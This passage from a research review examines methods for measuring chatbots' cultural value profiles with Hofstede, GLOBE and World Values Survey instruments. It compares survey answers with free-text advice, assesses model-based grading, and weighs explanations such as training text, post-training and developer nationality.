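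Extra wordings are a better use of money than extra runs. Write $w$ for the spread between wordings on one question after removing chance, $s$ for the sampling spread, $W$ for the number of wordings and $n$ for the runs of each. If the four individualism questions have the same spreads and vary independently, the typical error of the individualism score is

$$70\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{W} + \frac{s^2}{Wn}}$$

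The next table uses the sampling spread of 0.77 from the earlier example and an invented wording spread of 0.4. Every row requires 50 answers per question.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Typical error of the individualism score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 29 points |
| 5 | 10 | 15 points |
| 10 | 5 | 12 points |
| 25 | 2 | 9 points |

A study that used one wording would report only its chance error, about 8 points, and miss most of the 29 points. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin that supports this. Increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365.

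For each question, the report should give the average answer, the spread between runs of the same wording, the spread between wordings, the difference between the two orders, and the number of refusals. The researcher removes chance variation from the spread between wordings by subtracting $s^2/n$ from the variance of the wordings' averages, where $s^2$ is the variance between runs of the same wording and $n$ is the number of runs per wording.

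The formula above is useful for planning, but it assumes independence, which is often wrong. A warm tone might make a chatbot rate everything as more important, and much of that shift would cancel in a VSM score. So after collecting the answers, the researcher should calculate all six scores separately for each version of the instructions and report how much they vary. The same method works for GLOBE's nine practice scores.

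The nearest country can also differ between versions. A reasonable rule is to name a country only if it is nearest in at least nine out of ten versions for each order of the answer options. The cutoff is arbitrary, so it should be fixed in advance. No country should be named if refusals leave any of a dimension's questions unanswered, or if a respondent who gave the same answer to every question would match the same country.

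The rule could matter for Luther and Brown's results. GPT-4.1's match would move from the United States to Iran if its individualism score fell by 12 points. That takes a change of only a third of a point in the average answer to one question, which a new tone could easily cause. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are more likely to keep their American matches, but nobody has yet run the test.

When no country passes, the researcher can still publish the range of scores and how often a comparison held. For example, the researcher might report that a chatbot's individualism score ranged from 55 to 95 over 20 versions of the test, and that in 18 of them its default answers were closer to the answers it gave in its American role than in its Chinese role.

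## Comparing survey answers with what the chatbot writes freely

A chatbot can give consistent survey answers however the questions are worded and still behave differently in ordinary use. Users ask whether to take a job abroad, or how to tell a manager that a plan won't work, and they get several paragraphs back. Few ask for a rating of the importance of thrift from 1 to 5, so a survey score matters to users only if it predicts the advice in those paragraphs.

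To test whether a chatbot's survey answers match what it writes freely, a researcher gives the same version of the chatbot both the questionnaire and everyday requests that touch on the same dimensions. Someone then grades the written replies on each dimension, and the researcher compares the grades with the survey scores. Most published studies collected only the written replies, so readers have to compare them with questionnaires that other researchers gave to other models.

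### Ratings and written decisions on the GLOBE dimensions

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected both survey answers and free writing from four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and four Chinese ones (GLM-4, Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-14b). All eight are long out of date, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

For the ratings, the models answered 75 GLOBE questions on the scale from 1 to 7. Each prompt gave the model a job, such as middle manager of a company in a particular industry. The 2023 test of ChatGPT and Bard had used only 39 questions and named no setting. Asking all 75 questions for each of 489 jobs made 36,675 prompts, and each model answered each prompt three times.

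For the written part, the models responded to 900 dilemmas, 100 for each dimension. The researchers wrote ten per dimension, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In one dilemma, an employer has to choose between basing bonuses on merit and giving everyone in the same role the same amount, and briefly explain the choice. Four models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) then graded each reply from 1 to 7 against a list of traits, and a formula combined their grades.

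| | American models: ratings | American models: text | American managers | Chinese models: ratings | Chinese models: text | Chinese managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | 2.35 | 4.53 | 6.14 | 4.36 | 4.37 | 5.67 |
| Power distance | 3.41 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 4.70 | 2.53 | 3.10 |
| Institutional collectivism | 3.83 | 4.59 | 4.17 | 5.08 | 4.84 | 4.56 |
| In-group collectivism | 3.28 | 4.51 | 5.77 | 4.65 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
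| Gender egalitarianism | 3.77 | 6.83 | 5.06 | 4.23 | 6.23 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 3.36 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.48 | 5.28 |
| Assertiveness | 3.39 | 4.29 | 4.32 | 4.93 | 3.94 | 5.44 |
| Future orientation | 2.82 | 6.20 | 5.31 | 4.06 | 5.54 | 4.73 |
| Humane orientation | 2.97 | 6.29 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 5.27 | 5.32 |

The Chinese models scored higher than the American ones on all nine dimensions in the ratings, but in the text they scored significantly higher only on the two kinds of collectivism and significantly lower on five dimensions. The ratings also don't predict which dimensions a group of models will score high on in its writing. Across the nine dimensions, the rating and text averages correlate at −0.06 for the American models and −0.53 for the Chinese ones.

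A scoring error may explain part of the conflict. In the paper's sample rating question, 1 means "strongly agree", and GLOBE's own scoring reverses answers to questions of this kind. Karinshak and colleagues don't mention reversing any answers, and they write that numerical answers needed no further scoring. Reversing all the American models' averages by subtracting them from 8 would shrink their mean gap from the American managers from 1.68 points to 0.63. But the same change would widen the Chinese models' gap from 0.82 to 1.37, so a missed reversal can't explain the whole conflict. GLM-4 averaged more than 5 on every dimension, which looks like a tendency to choose high numbers.

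The researchers suspected such habits too. They consider the freely written text far more accurate than the survey answers, partly because the eight models' texts are more alike than their answers. However, similar training in how an assistant should behave could also make the texts alike. Every model's text averaged more than 6 on gender egalitarianism, well above the scores of managers in either country.

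The managers' figures in the table are GLOBE's value scores, which describe how society should be. They suit the dilemmas, which ask what someone should do, better than they suit the sample rating question, which describes how an organization is. Although the Chinese models wrote somewhat more collectivist replies than the American models, their text was on average closer to the American managers' values (0.66 points away) than to the Chinese managers' (0.87 points away). The difference in collectivism could come from language, because the Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American ones in English.

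### Loosening the format of Hofstede's questions

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, the 24 VSM questions and ten from the World Values Survey in four formats. The model had to choose a listed answer, choose from the same list in reverse order, take a clear stance in its own words, or express itself freely. GPT-4o then matched each written reply to the nearest survey answer. In every prompt the model played a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, so the study measures how models portray Germany, Bangladesh and the United States, not their default profiles.

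For the VSM, Kabir and colleagues used the same measure as Cao and colleagues, the rank correlation between a model's six dimension scores and the country's. The table shows the average correlation across the five models.

| Country and language | Listed answers | Reversed list | Clear stance | Free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Germany, English | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
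| Germany, German | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Bangladesh, English | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when the response format is less restrictive. The average correlations support this only for the United States. For Germany, the average rose from negative to roughly zero when the models wrote freely. For Bangladesh, writing freely made no difference in English and reduced alignment in Bengali, where the replies often gave little reasoning. The correlations also depend on the scoring constants, and few of the individual correlations are statistically significant.

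Results on the World Values Survey questions are similar. In English, switching from listed answers to free expression raised the average match, with partial credit for near misses, from 59 to 67 percent for the United States and from 69 to 72 percent for Germany, but lowered it from 73 to 72 percent for Bangladesh. Most of the published Bengali figures repeat the English ones shifted by one column, evidently a copying error.

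The free version changed the question as well as the format. The VSM asks how important pleasant colleagues are to the respondent. The free version asks for an opinion on the proposition "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance," which is about a whole nation and states the most extreme answer. The improvement for the United States may therefore come from asking about Americans in general. As with asking for reasons, a closer match with people's answers doesn't prove that a format measures the chatbot better.

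About 5 to 7 percent of the free replies for Germany and the United States matched no survey answer, a result that a list of answers would have hidden. Most of these replies were about God and abortion. Some said, for instance, that faith is a private matter. Every reply for Bangladesh matched a survey answer, as did every reply for the Philippines, which the researchers added as a check. They think the unmatched replies accurately reflect secular societies that value self-expression. The models may instead hedge on sensitive subjects unless the named country has a reputation for firm religious views.

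### Advice to people from named countries

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, prepared 50 requests for advice on each of five Hofstede dimensions, leaving out indulgence. In one request, a person asks whether to take a medicine that protects the family but makes the person ill every day. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had to choose between two options for each request, one for each end of the dimension. The researchers tested the models in two ways, by telling them to imagine being from one of 36 countries and by only translating the request into a language closely tied to that country.

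The researchers then correlated the countries' published scores with how often the advice favored the matching option. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports the same kind of correlation for VSM answers, so the two can be roughly compared. The survey figures are averages over ten models, and the advice figures are averages over five.

| | Survey, nationality named in English | Advice, nationality named in English | Survey, language only | Advice, language only |
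|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Power distance | 0.62 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Masculinity | 0.37 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 | −0.13 |

The two studies tested different models and countries, so small differences between their results mean little. But the difference for power distance was large, with 0.62 in the survey and slightly below zero in the advice. A model that answers the survey as people in a hierarchical society would may still advise people there to speak up to their boss. Only individualism was clearly positive in both kinds of advice, at about half its strength in the survey.

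The advice study's text and table disagree about which results are significant. The text reports only one significant correlation, 0.71 for GPT-4o on individualism in widely used languages. The table marks most of the correlations as significant, including one of 0.02. With only 36 countries, a correlation that small couldn't be significant, so the marks probably come from counting every reply as a separate observation.

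The models gave mostly collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States. Kharchenko and colleagues treat this as a sign of inaccurate training data because they used the revised country scores, in which the two countries are similar. By Hofstede's older individualism scores, 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States, the models got the difference right.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the audit from April 2026, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It asked them for advice on ten dilemmas, involving matters such as an arranged marriage, aging parents and a manager's mistake, for users from ten countries. Two other models graded the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the user's country. The gap was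 largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points.

The size of these gaps is doubtful. The audit uses a single survey question to represent a country's view of each dilemma, such as the importance of religion for a dilemma about seeing a therapist. Several national averages are exactly 1 or 5, which would mean everyone in the country gave the same extreme answer.

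The grades don't depend on those averages. When the user named a country in English, the grades averaged 3.05 for India, 3.50 for China, Japan and Mexico, and 4.40 for Germany. When the user wrote in English without naming a country, they averaged 4.23. So the advice leaned toward the individual by default, and naming a country reduced that lean for most countries but didn't remove it.

A questionnaire might not have predicted how these chatbots compare when they give advice. In Luther and Brown's VSM test, GPT-5 scored 52 points higher than Claude Opus 4 on individualism. In the audit, later models from the same two companies were nearly identical, at 0.92 and 0.89 points above the survey answers. Because the model versions differ, this contrast is only suggestive. Compared with the survey answers, the advice was most individualist on women's careers and arranged marriage, and slightly more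 deferential on challenging a manager. The VSM's questions are mostly about work, so they could easily miss how a chatbot advises people about marriage.

*PLURAL*, the dataset released in July 2026, reuses Karinshak and colleagues' 900 dilemmas to test whether training can change what a model writes. Telling Llama 3.1 8B which country the user came from reduced its average error against that country's GLOBE scores by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent. Including the country's nine scores in the instructions often did no better than giving it nothing. The researchers then trained it on roughly 18,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies per country, which other models had written from people's survey answers. This reduced the error by 15.7 percent (Japan) to 27.7 percent (India).

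### Debates and dilemmas in English and Chinese

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (February 2026) uses statements from Kialo, a debate website. From 1,534 debates, the researchers kept 281 statements that bear on Hofstede's dimensions, such as a proposal to ban unpaid internships. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 argued for and against each statement, then agreed or disagreed with it. Agreeing with the ban, for example, counts toward low power distance.

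The study concludes that models reflect the country that made them, because the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries on all six dimensions. But that comparison leaves out every statement on which the American and Chinese models agreed, which exaggerates the difference. When all the statements were included and each model answered in its home language, Qwen resembled China's profile but DeepSeek did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, DeepSeek scored −0.43 on power distance, lower than GPT-4.1's −0.10, although China's published score is twice that of the United States.

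The questionnaire results match the debate results here. In Luther and Brown's study, DeepSeek-V3's answers were also closer to those of the United States than to those of China, even when the model was prompted in Chinese and given a Chinese role.

Switching between English and Chinese made a significant difference in only 4 of 24 comparisons. One was DeepSeek's power distance, which was lower in Chinese than in English. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier release of the model some of the LLM-GLOBE dilemmas and found the opposite, with its Chinese replies showing more respect for hierarchy, and more in-group collectivism, than its English ones. The difference in topics may explain the conflict, since a model could favor egalitarian policies and still advise deference at the office. The 2025 result is also less certain because the researchers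 report no dimension scores.

They also noticed two things that a score would not show. In English, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before it answered these dilemmas, but in Chinese it often wrote none. And when they asked the model in Chinese whether an invented country should share its energy technology with a rival, it described China's policies, although the question hadn't mentioned China.

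### When a model does the grading

People can grade a few hundred replies, but larger studies need a model to grade them. That model was trained on much the same text as the chatbots it grades, so it may treat an individualist reply as neutral.

If a grader rates every reply half a point too high, the error cancels when a researcher compares two chatbots. Karinshak and colleagues rely on this argument, but their own figures suggest that the error differs between languages. They had people rate 216 replies and used 144 of these to fit the formula that combines the models' grades:

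$$S = 0.619\,G + 0.433\,C - 0.016\,E + 0.014\,Q - 0.372\,L + b$$

Here $G$, $C$, $E$ and $Q$ are the grades from GPT-4, Claude, Ernie and Qwen, $L$ is 1 for a reply in Chinese and 0 for one in English, and $b$ is a constant. The equation gives almost no weight to the two Chinese graders, Ernie and Qwen. The −0.372 means that when the models gave a Chinese reply and an English reply the same grades, people rated the Chinese one about 0.37 points lower.

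The American models' text scored 0.17 points higher than the Chinese models' on performance orientation and 0.35 higher on assertiveness. Both differences would reverse without the correction, which subtracted 0.37 points from the Chinese replies' scores. A single correction for all nine dimensions may also be too simple, because a grader could score Chinese replies about hierarchy too high and those about gender too low.

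On the remaining 72 replies, the formula was off by 0.64 points on average. Averaging over 100 replies cancels most random error of that size, but not a consistent error in one direction. All 216 replies came from the same 27 dilemmas, so the check is weak evidence of how well the formula works on the other 873 dilemmas.

Other studies checked their grading less thoroughly or against an easier standard. In *PLURAL*, GPT-5 Mini graded the text, and its grades agreed almost perfectly with those of two stronger models. But all three models can share a bias, and the human ratings in the LLM-GLOBE study don't validate GPT-5 Mini's grades because they covered other graders and a fitted formula. In the April 2026 audit, the two graders' scores correlated at only 0.575, and no person rated the replies. The audit also gave the graders the user's country, so they may have graded advice as collectivist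 partly because it was for someone in Japan.

The four models tested in the debate study also labeled which dimensions each statement measured and in which direction. Four people reviewed 81 of these labels and confirmed that the statement was relevant to the dimension about 95 percent of the time. The reviewers came from the United States and Europe, so nobody checked the labels from a Chinese point of view. Kabir and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o on about 96 percent of 200 replies, but matching a reply to a survey answer takes less judgment than rating how collectivist the reply is.

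*PLURAL* has the most informative human check. In one comparison, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan read pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the one more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of their choosing the trained model's reply over the original model's was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result wasn't significantly better than chance. The comparison used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' grades differed most, so it supports the direction of the grades on clear cases but not their exact size.

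A good check would have people from each country rate a random sample of replies on every dimension, without seeing the model's name or the grader's score. The researcher would report the grader's average error for each language and dimension. If the grader rates Chinese replies 0.4 points too high and English ones correctly, its error shifts the measured gap between the two languages by 0.4 points.

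### When to add free text

A researcher who wants to claim that a chatbot gives culturally slanted advice should test the advice itself, because survey answers have so far predicted it poorly. Free text is also useful when the survey result looks suspicious, for instance because the chatbot refused several questions or mostly chose the midpoint. A researcher who only wants to compare two wordings of the VSM, or to repeat an earlier study, doesn't need free text.

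A small first test could use ten ordinary requests per dimension, half about work and half about private life, given to the same chatbot version that took the survey. The requests should allow answers between the two ends of the dimension, since most of these studies made the model pick one side. Each request should have several wordings, and each wording should be run once with no country named and once with the user's country named. Four wordings would give 80 replies per dimension, few enough for people to grade without a model's help.

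If the survey and the text agree on a dimension across several chatbots, researchers can monitor that dimension with the survey, which takes less work, and occasionally sample new text to check that the two still agree. If they disagree, claims about what users receive should be based on the text.

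## What could explain a chatbot's cultural profile

When a chatbot's default profile is closest to that of the United States, researchers usually attribute this to the training text, but few test that explanation against others. The resemblance could also come from later training that teaches the chatbot to give approved answers, or from a tendency to choose middle or agreeable options. The chatbot may just be describing the "average person" it was told to play. Some people would also expect a chatbot to reflect its developer's home country.

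| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mix of languages and countries in the training text | Chatbots from different companies have similar defaults. The lean exists before later training and may change with the language of the question |
| Developer's home country | Chinese chatbots resemble China and American ones the United States, in any language |
| Later training toward approved answers | The finished chatbot has a different default from its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text |
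| Habit of choosing middle or agreeable answers | The nearest country changes when the researcher reverses the scale or the statements |
| Description of the "average person" | The default changes when the researcher asks for the chatbot's own judgment instead |

These causes can work together. American text could, for example, shape how a chatbot describes the average person.

### Whose text the models learn from

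Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, put the World Values Survey to an OpenAI GPT model and collected 1,000 answers to each question. Across 262 variables, the answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The researchers also found that the model's answers followed a country's averages less closely the more culturally distant that country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations.

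The researchers think the training text is the most likely cause, because people in rich, well-connected countries write a disproportionate share of what is online. If so, internet use in a country should predict how closely the chatbot's answers match that country's. It did (0.69), but income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index predicted the match better (both 0.85). Rich countries have many values in common as well as good internet connections, so these figures can't show whether shared values or internet use explains the match.

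*Implicit bias in digital health* compares groups of people as well as countries. It reports that models represent the health attitudes of internet users more accurately than those of other people, which fits the training-text explanation. However, the models were also more accurate for better-educated and richer people, who are more likely to be online.

A 2024 result from Tao and colleagues is harder to explain by the amount of text each country produces. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, they tested five GPT versions released between 2020 and 2024, and all five leaned toward self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, only 0.20 units away on the map of values, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were closest to Sweden's. Finland and Sweden have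 too few people to have written much of the training text.

When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average human being born and living in Finland, its distance from Finland grew to 2.43. Its default profile therefore probably didn't come from Finnish writing. Liberal attitudes from many sources, or from later training, may have produced a profile that happens to match Finland's.

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes for the lean toward self-expression: the English wording of the questions, the balance of the training text, and the values of OpenAI's American developers. They didn't test which was right.

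### Chinese and Arabic models

Nguyen and Ahmad used the same ten questions to place models from several countries on the map. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on self-expression, well inside the same half of the map as the GPT models. Together with Yi-6B, another Chinese model, they averaged 2.80, compared with 3.09 for the six Western models that could be placed. Changing the tone of the instructions can move a model much further than this 0.29-point gap.

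The groups differed more on the map's other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. The Chinese models averaged 1.92 and the Western ones −0.29, so the Chinese models were more secular, as East Asian countries tend to be. But this difference comes mostly from the two smaller Qwen models. The largest Qwen model scored −0.60, so the difference is weak evidence of a Chinese influence.

AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, has no position because it refused the question about national pride and, under some instructions, other questions too. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the refused answer with the midpoint, which put the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. It also made the model less self-expressive than any of the ten models they could place, a difference in the direction of Arab countries. Because both results depend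 on an invented answer, they don't show whether Arabic training text produces Arab values.

The Hofstede results are similar. Luther and Brown found that the default profiles of the two DeepSeek models differed from China's by an average of more than 40 points per dimension, more than the other models' profiles did. The exact distance depends on the scoring constants.

These cases count against developer nationality more clearly than against training text. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, so developer nationality predicts the wrong country for their models. The mix of text their models were trained on is much less certain. A model may have been trained on a lot of Chinese text but even more English text, and questions in English may draw mainly on the English text. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's profile reflects its training data and not its country of origin. Their results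 support the claim about country of origin, but they didn't examine any training data.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested how well models from the United States, Poland and China portray people from those three countries. No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese people. It was by far the smallest of the three, which may be part of the reason.

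There is some evidence on the other side. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* selectively compares American and Chinese models and describes deliberate manipulation of web-scale training text as unlikely, which would make later training the more probable source of any national difference. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and the Chinese ErnieBot. But the two chatbots differ in many ways besides nationality, including the text they learned from.

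### What English questions leave open

Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so Qwen might look more Chinese in Chinese, and AceGPT might refuse less in Arabic. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested the first possibility with 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Eight models gave a percentage for each possible answer, and the researchers scored the match with each country's answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the scores for China, with no nationality assigned:

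| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.812 | 0.837 |

All eight models matched China better in Chinese than in English, as most models did in Luther and Brown's companion paper. But this doesn't support the nationality explanation, because in Chinese the two GPT models matched China slightly better than the three Chinese models did. The training-text explanation fits this result better, since American companies also train on Chinese text. Even in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 matched China less closely than it matched the United States in English (0.897).

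Other studies found weaker or less consistent effects of language, and none of this evidence applies directly to Arabic. Someone would need to give AceGPT the original questions in Arabic and count the refusals again.

### Training toward approved answers

*Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation, cites an evaluation in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by nationality. Alignment is the later training that shapes a model's behavior. Testing a model before and after alignment is the most direct way to see its effect.

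*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared open models before and after alignment training, using survey questions on global issues. Before this training, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they all agreed more with Americans. This is good evidence that alignment training can create an American lean. The earlier agreement with Nigerians may mean little, because a base model that spreads its answers widely can match a country with divided opinions by chance.

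*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the spread of models' answers when they played people from 12 countries. The standard deviation of the models' answers, divided by that of real people's answers, was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio dropped to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training after the base model, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages didn't restore the spread, and a gap opened between Western and other countries.

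Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) trained 12 copies of each of three models, one toward each end of Hofstede's six dimensions. Each training question described an everyday decision and offered two actions, one for each end of a dimension. After a small part of the first pass through the training data, the copies chose the trained end on nearly all new questions, even if the original model had leaned the other way. The lean carried over to work and family, topics left out of the training, and to free writing.

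The training also made the copies worse at answering from the opposite point of view. When told to favor collectivism, for example, a copy trained toward individualism increasingly chose the individualist action, usually because it could no longer identify the collectivist one. This could be one reason chatbots with a strong default portray some nationalities badly. The effect is probably weaker in commercial chatbots, which learn from a mixture of examples rather than from one side.

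A mixture can still produce a strong lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers from two American groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100 percent and measured agreement with

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. If 60 percent of the examples came from the first group, a model that copied the balance of its data would score 0.60. With direct answers, the models tended to go further toward the larger group on questions that the training had covered. Letting them reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration, but not the lean itself. If the same happens with nationalities, a modest majority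 of American opinions in the examples could produce a clearly American default.

The choice of training examples also matters. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on two popular sets of example conversations. On immigration, one set raised a small Llama model's share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, while the other hardly changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The next stage, in which the model learns to favor preferred replies over rejected ones, usually changed little. In the standard data for that stage, the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values.

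The first set consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and the new models apparently picked up its neutral manner. Liu and colleagues used a model with a political lean to generate training examples for smaller models, which acquired the lean even though the examples contained no explicit opinion questions. A Chinese chatbot trained on an American chatbot's replies could acquire the American one's values in the same way, which would explain why chatbots from rival countries have similar defaults.

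Later training doesn't always shift models in the same direction, however. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how base and finished models handle conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Later training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to favor personal preferences, but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow norms more.

It also offers few chances to learn about culture. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a model to label culturally specific material in popular training datasets. They found it in 65 percent of sampled pretraining documents, 12 percent of supervised fine-tuning prompts, 18 percent of preference training prompts and under 1 percent of reasoning prompts. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the pretraining sample had the same number of documents from every language except English, which had more. A prompt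 without a cultural label can also lead to a reply that expresses values, such as advice to do whatever makes you happy.

These experiments show that later training can set a default, but not that it did so in the chatbots Luther and Brown tested. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 have public base versions, so someone could give those the VSM and compare their answers with the chatbots' answers. If the answers from DeepSeek-V3's base version already resemble those from the United States, later training can't be the only cause.

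### Cautious answers and the "average person"

A habit of choosing the middle of the scale explains much of Bard's GLOBE result, since a respondent who answered 4 to every question had the same nearest society as Bard. Other surveys also show signs of a pull toward the middle. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which models moved all cultures toward a moderate global average. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that DeepSeek-R1 matched its six closest countries about equally well, and suggests that the model gives an average view across countries.

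But a habit of moderation can't explain the GPT models' position on the values map. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two other models answered 10, the top of the scale. Either training toward tolerant, inoffensive replies or a habit of picking high numbers would explain that answer, and reversing the scale would distinguish between the two. The refusals are also more likely to come from later training than from a habit of moderation, which would have produced a 5 or a 6.

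The role of "average person" is harder to rule out as an explanation because so many tests assign it. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as people in Western countries typically do, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. So when a researcher tells GPT to answer as an average person, its answers may reflect a Western idea of people in general rather than the values behind its own advice.

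Varying the wording of the instructions doesn't help if every version gives the model a human role. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 sets of instructions all told the model it was some kind of human being. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 234 occupations, from accountant to dancer. Most answers stayed in the Western-leaning part of the values map. But the instructions still began with phrases such as "You are an average human being", although the researchers note that they don't believe such a person exists.

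Some evidence comes from tasks that don't depend on this role. *DiSCo* (2026) tested which of 12 cultures six models favored when they knew nothing about the user. British and American culture together accounted for 35 percent of the choices, about twice what an even split would give them, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the most concentrated preferences. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, chatbots also gave individualist advice by default. So the lean isn't only a description of the average person, though the role may still affect the survey scores. A researcher could measure the role's effect by asking the VSM questions with it, with a request for the chatbot's own judgment, and with no introduction.

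### An individual or an aggregate

Even if researchers know what caused a chatbot's score, the score must also be meaningful at the level where they use it, whether that is the individual or the society. Hofstede's organization warns in *Research and VSM* that one person's scores reflect both culture and character. Messner and colleagues reply that a model trained on many people's writing works at the aggregate level, as a society does.

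This fits a base model better than a finished chatbot. Companies train a chatbot to behave like a single assistant, usually a considerate and even-tempered one, and that manner works much like a person's character. Hofstede's objection therefore still applies, no matter how many runs the researcher averages. Ziaei's results suggest that the finished model also loses much of the variety found in a population.

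A mixture of writers can also produce a misleading average. Suppose a model averaged the answers of its writers perfectly, and half of them were American and half Chinese. Using the older published individualism scores of 91 and 20, the model would score

$$0.5 \times 91 + 0.5 \times 20 = 55.5$$

Of the six countries in Luther and Brown's study, India would be the nearest on this dimension, at 48, although no Indian wrote any of the text. The real mixture is far more complicated, and people who write more count for more in it.

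If a model were like a society, its answers should also relate to one another as a society's do. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier on two of the main patterns that distinguish countries' answers, even though its answers were closest to those of Western countries. *Faithful or evasive?* repeats a warning against using human scales on AI without establishing measurement invariance, which means checking that the questions measure the same thing in people and in AI. Nobody has shown this for chatbots and countries on the VSM or GLOBE.

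Hofstede's rules also exclude using the VSM to compare organizations, occupations or other social categories. The people whose writing ended up in a training set are more like a social category than a nation, and there is no matched group in France or Japan to compare them with.

So the reply doesn't make a chatbot's default scores comparable with a country's. It is a better defense of Messner's later estimates for named countries, because a model can draw on what many people wrote about each country.

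### What "inherent" would require

A bias is inherent in a model if it comes from the model rather than the test. It should therefore persist when the researcher changes the wording, the language and the task, though its strength may vary somewhat. A bias that appears only when an English questionnaire addresses an "average person" would not count as inherent.

The broad Western lean meets this standard fairly well. It persists when the wording changes in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, and it appears in chatbots' advice as well as their survey answers. It is least consistent across languages, since several models' answers move closer to China's when the questions are in Chinese. One could still call a lean inherent if it reliably appears in English, but should then specify the language.

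A persistent lean in a chatbot's answers counts as cultural bias only if it follows the meaning of the answers when the researcher reverses the scale or asks for free text. A preference for the middle of the scale can also persist, and may be just as much a part of the model, but it isn't cultural.

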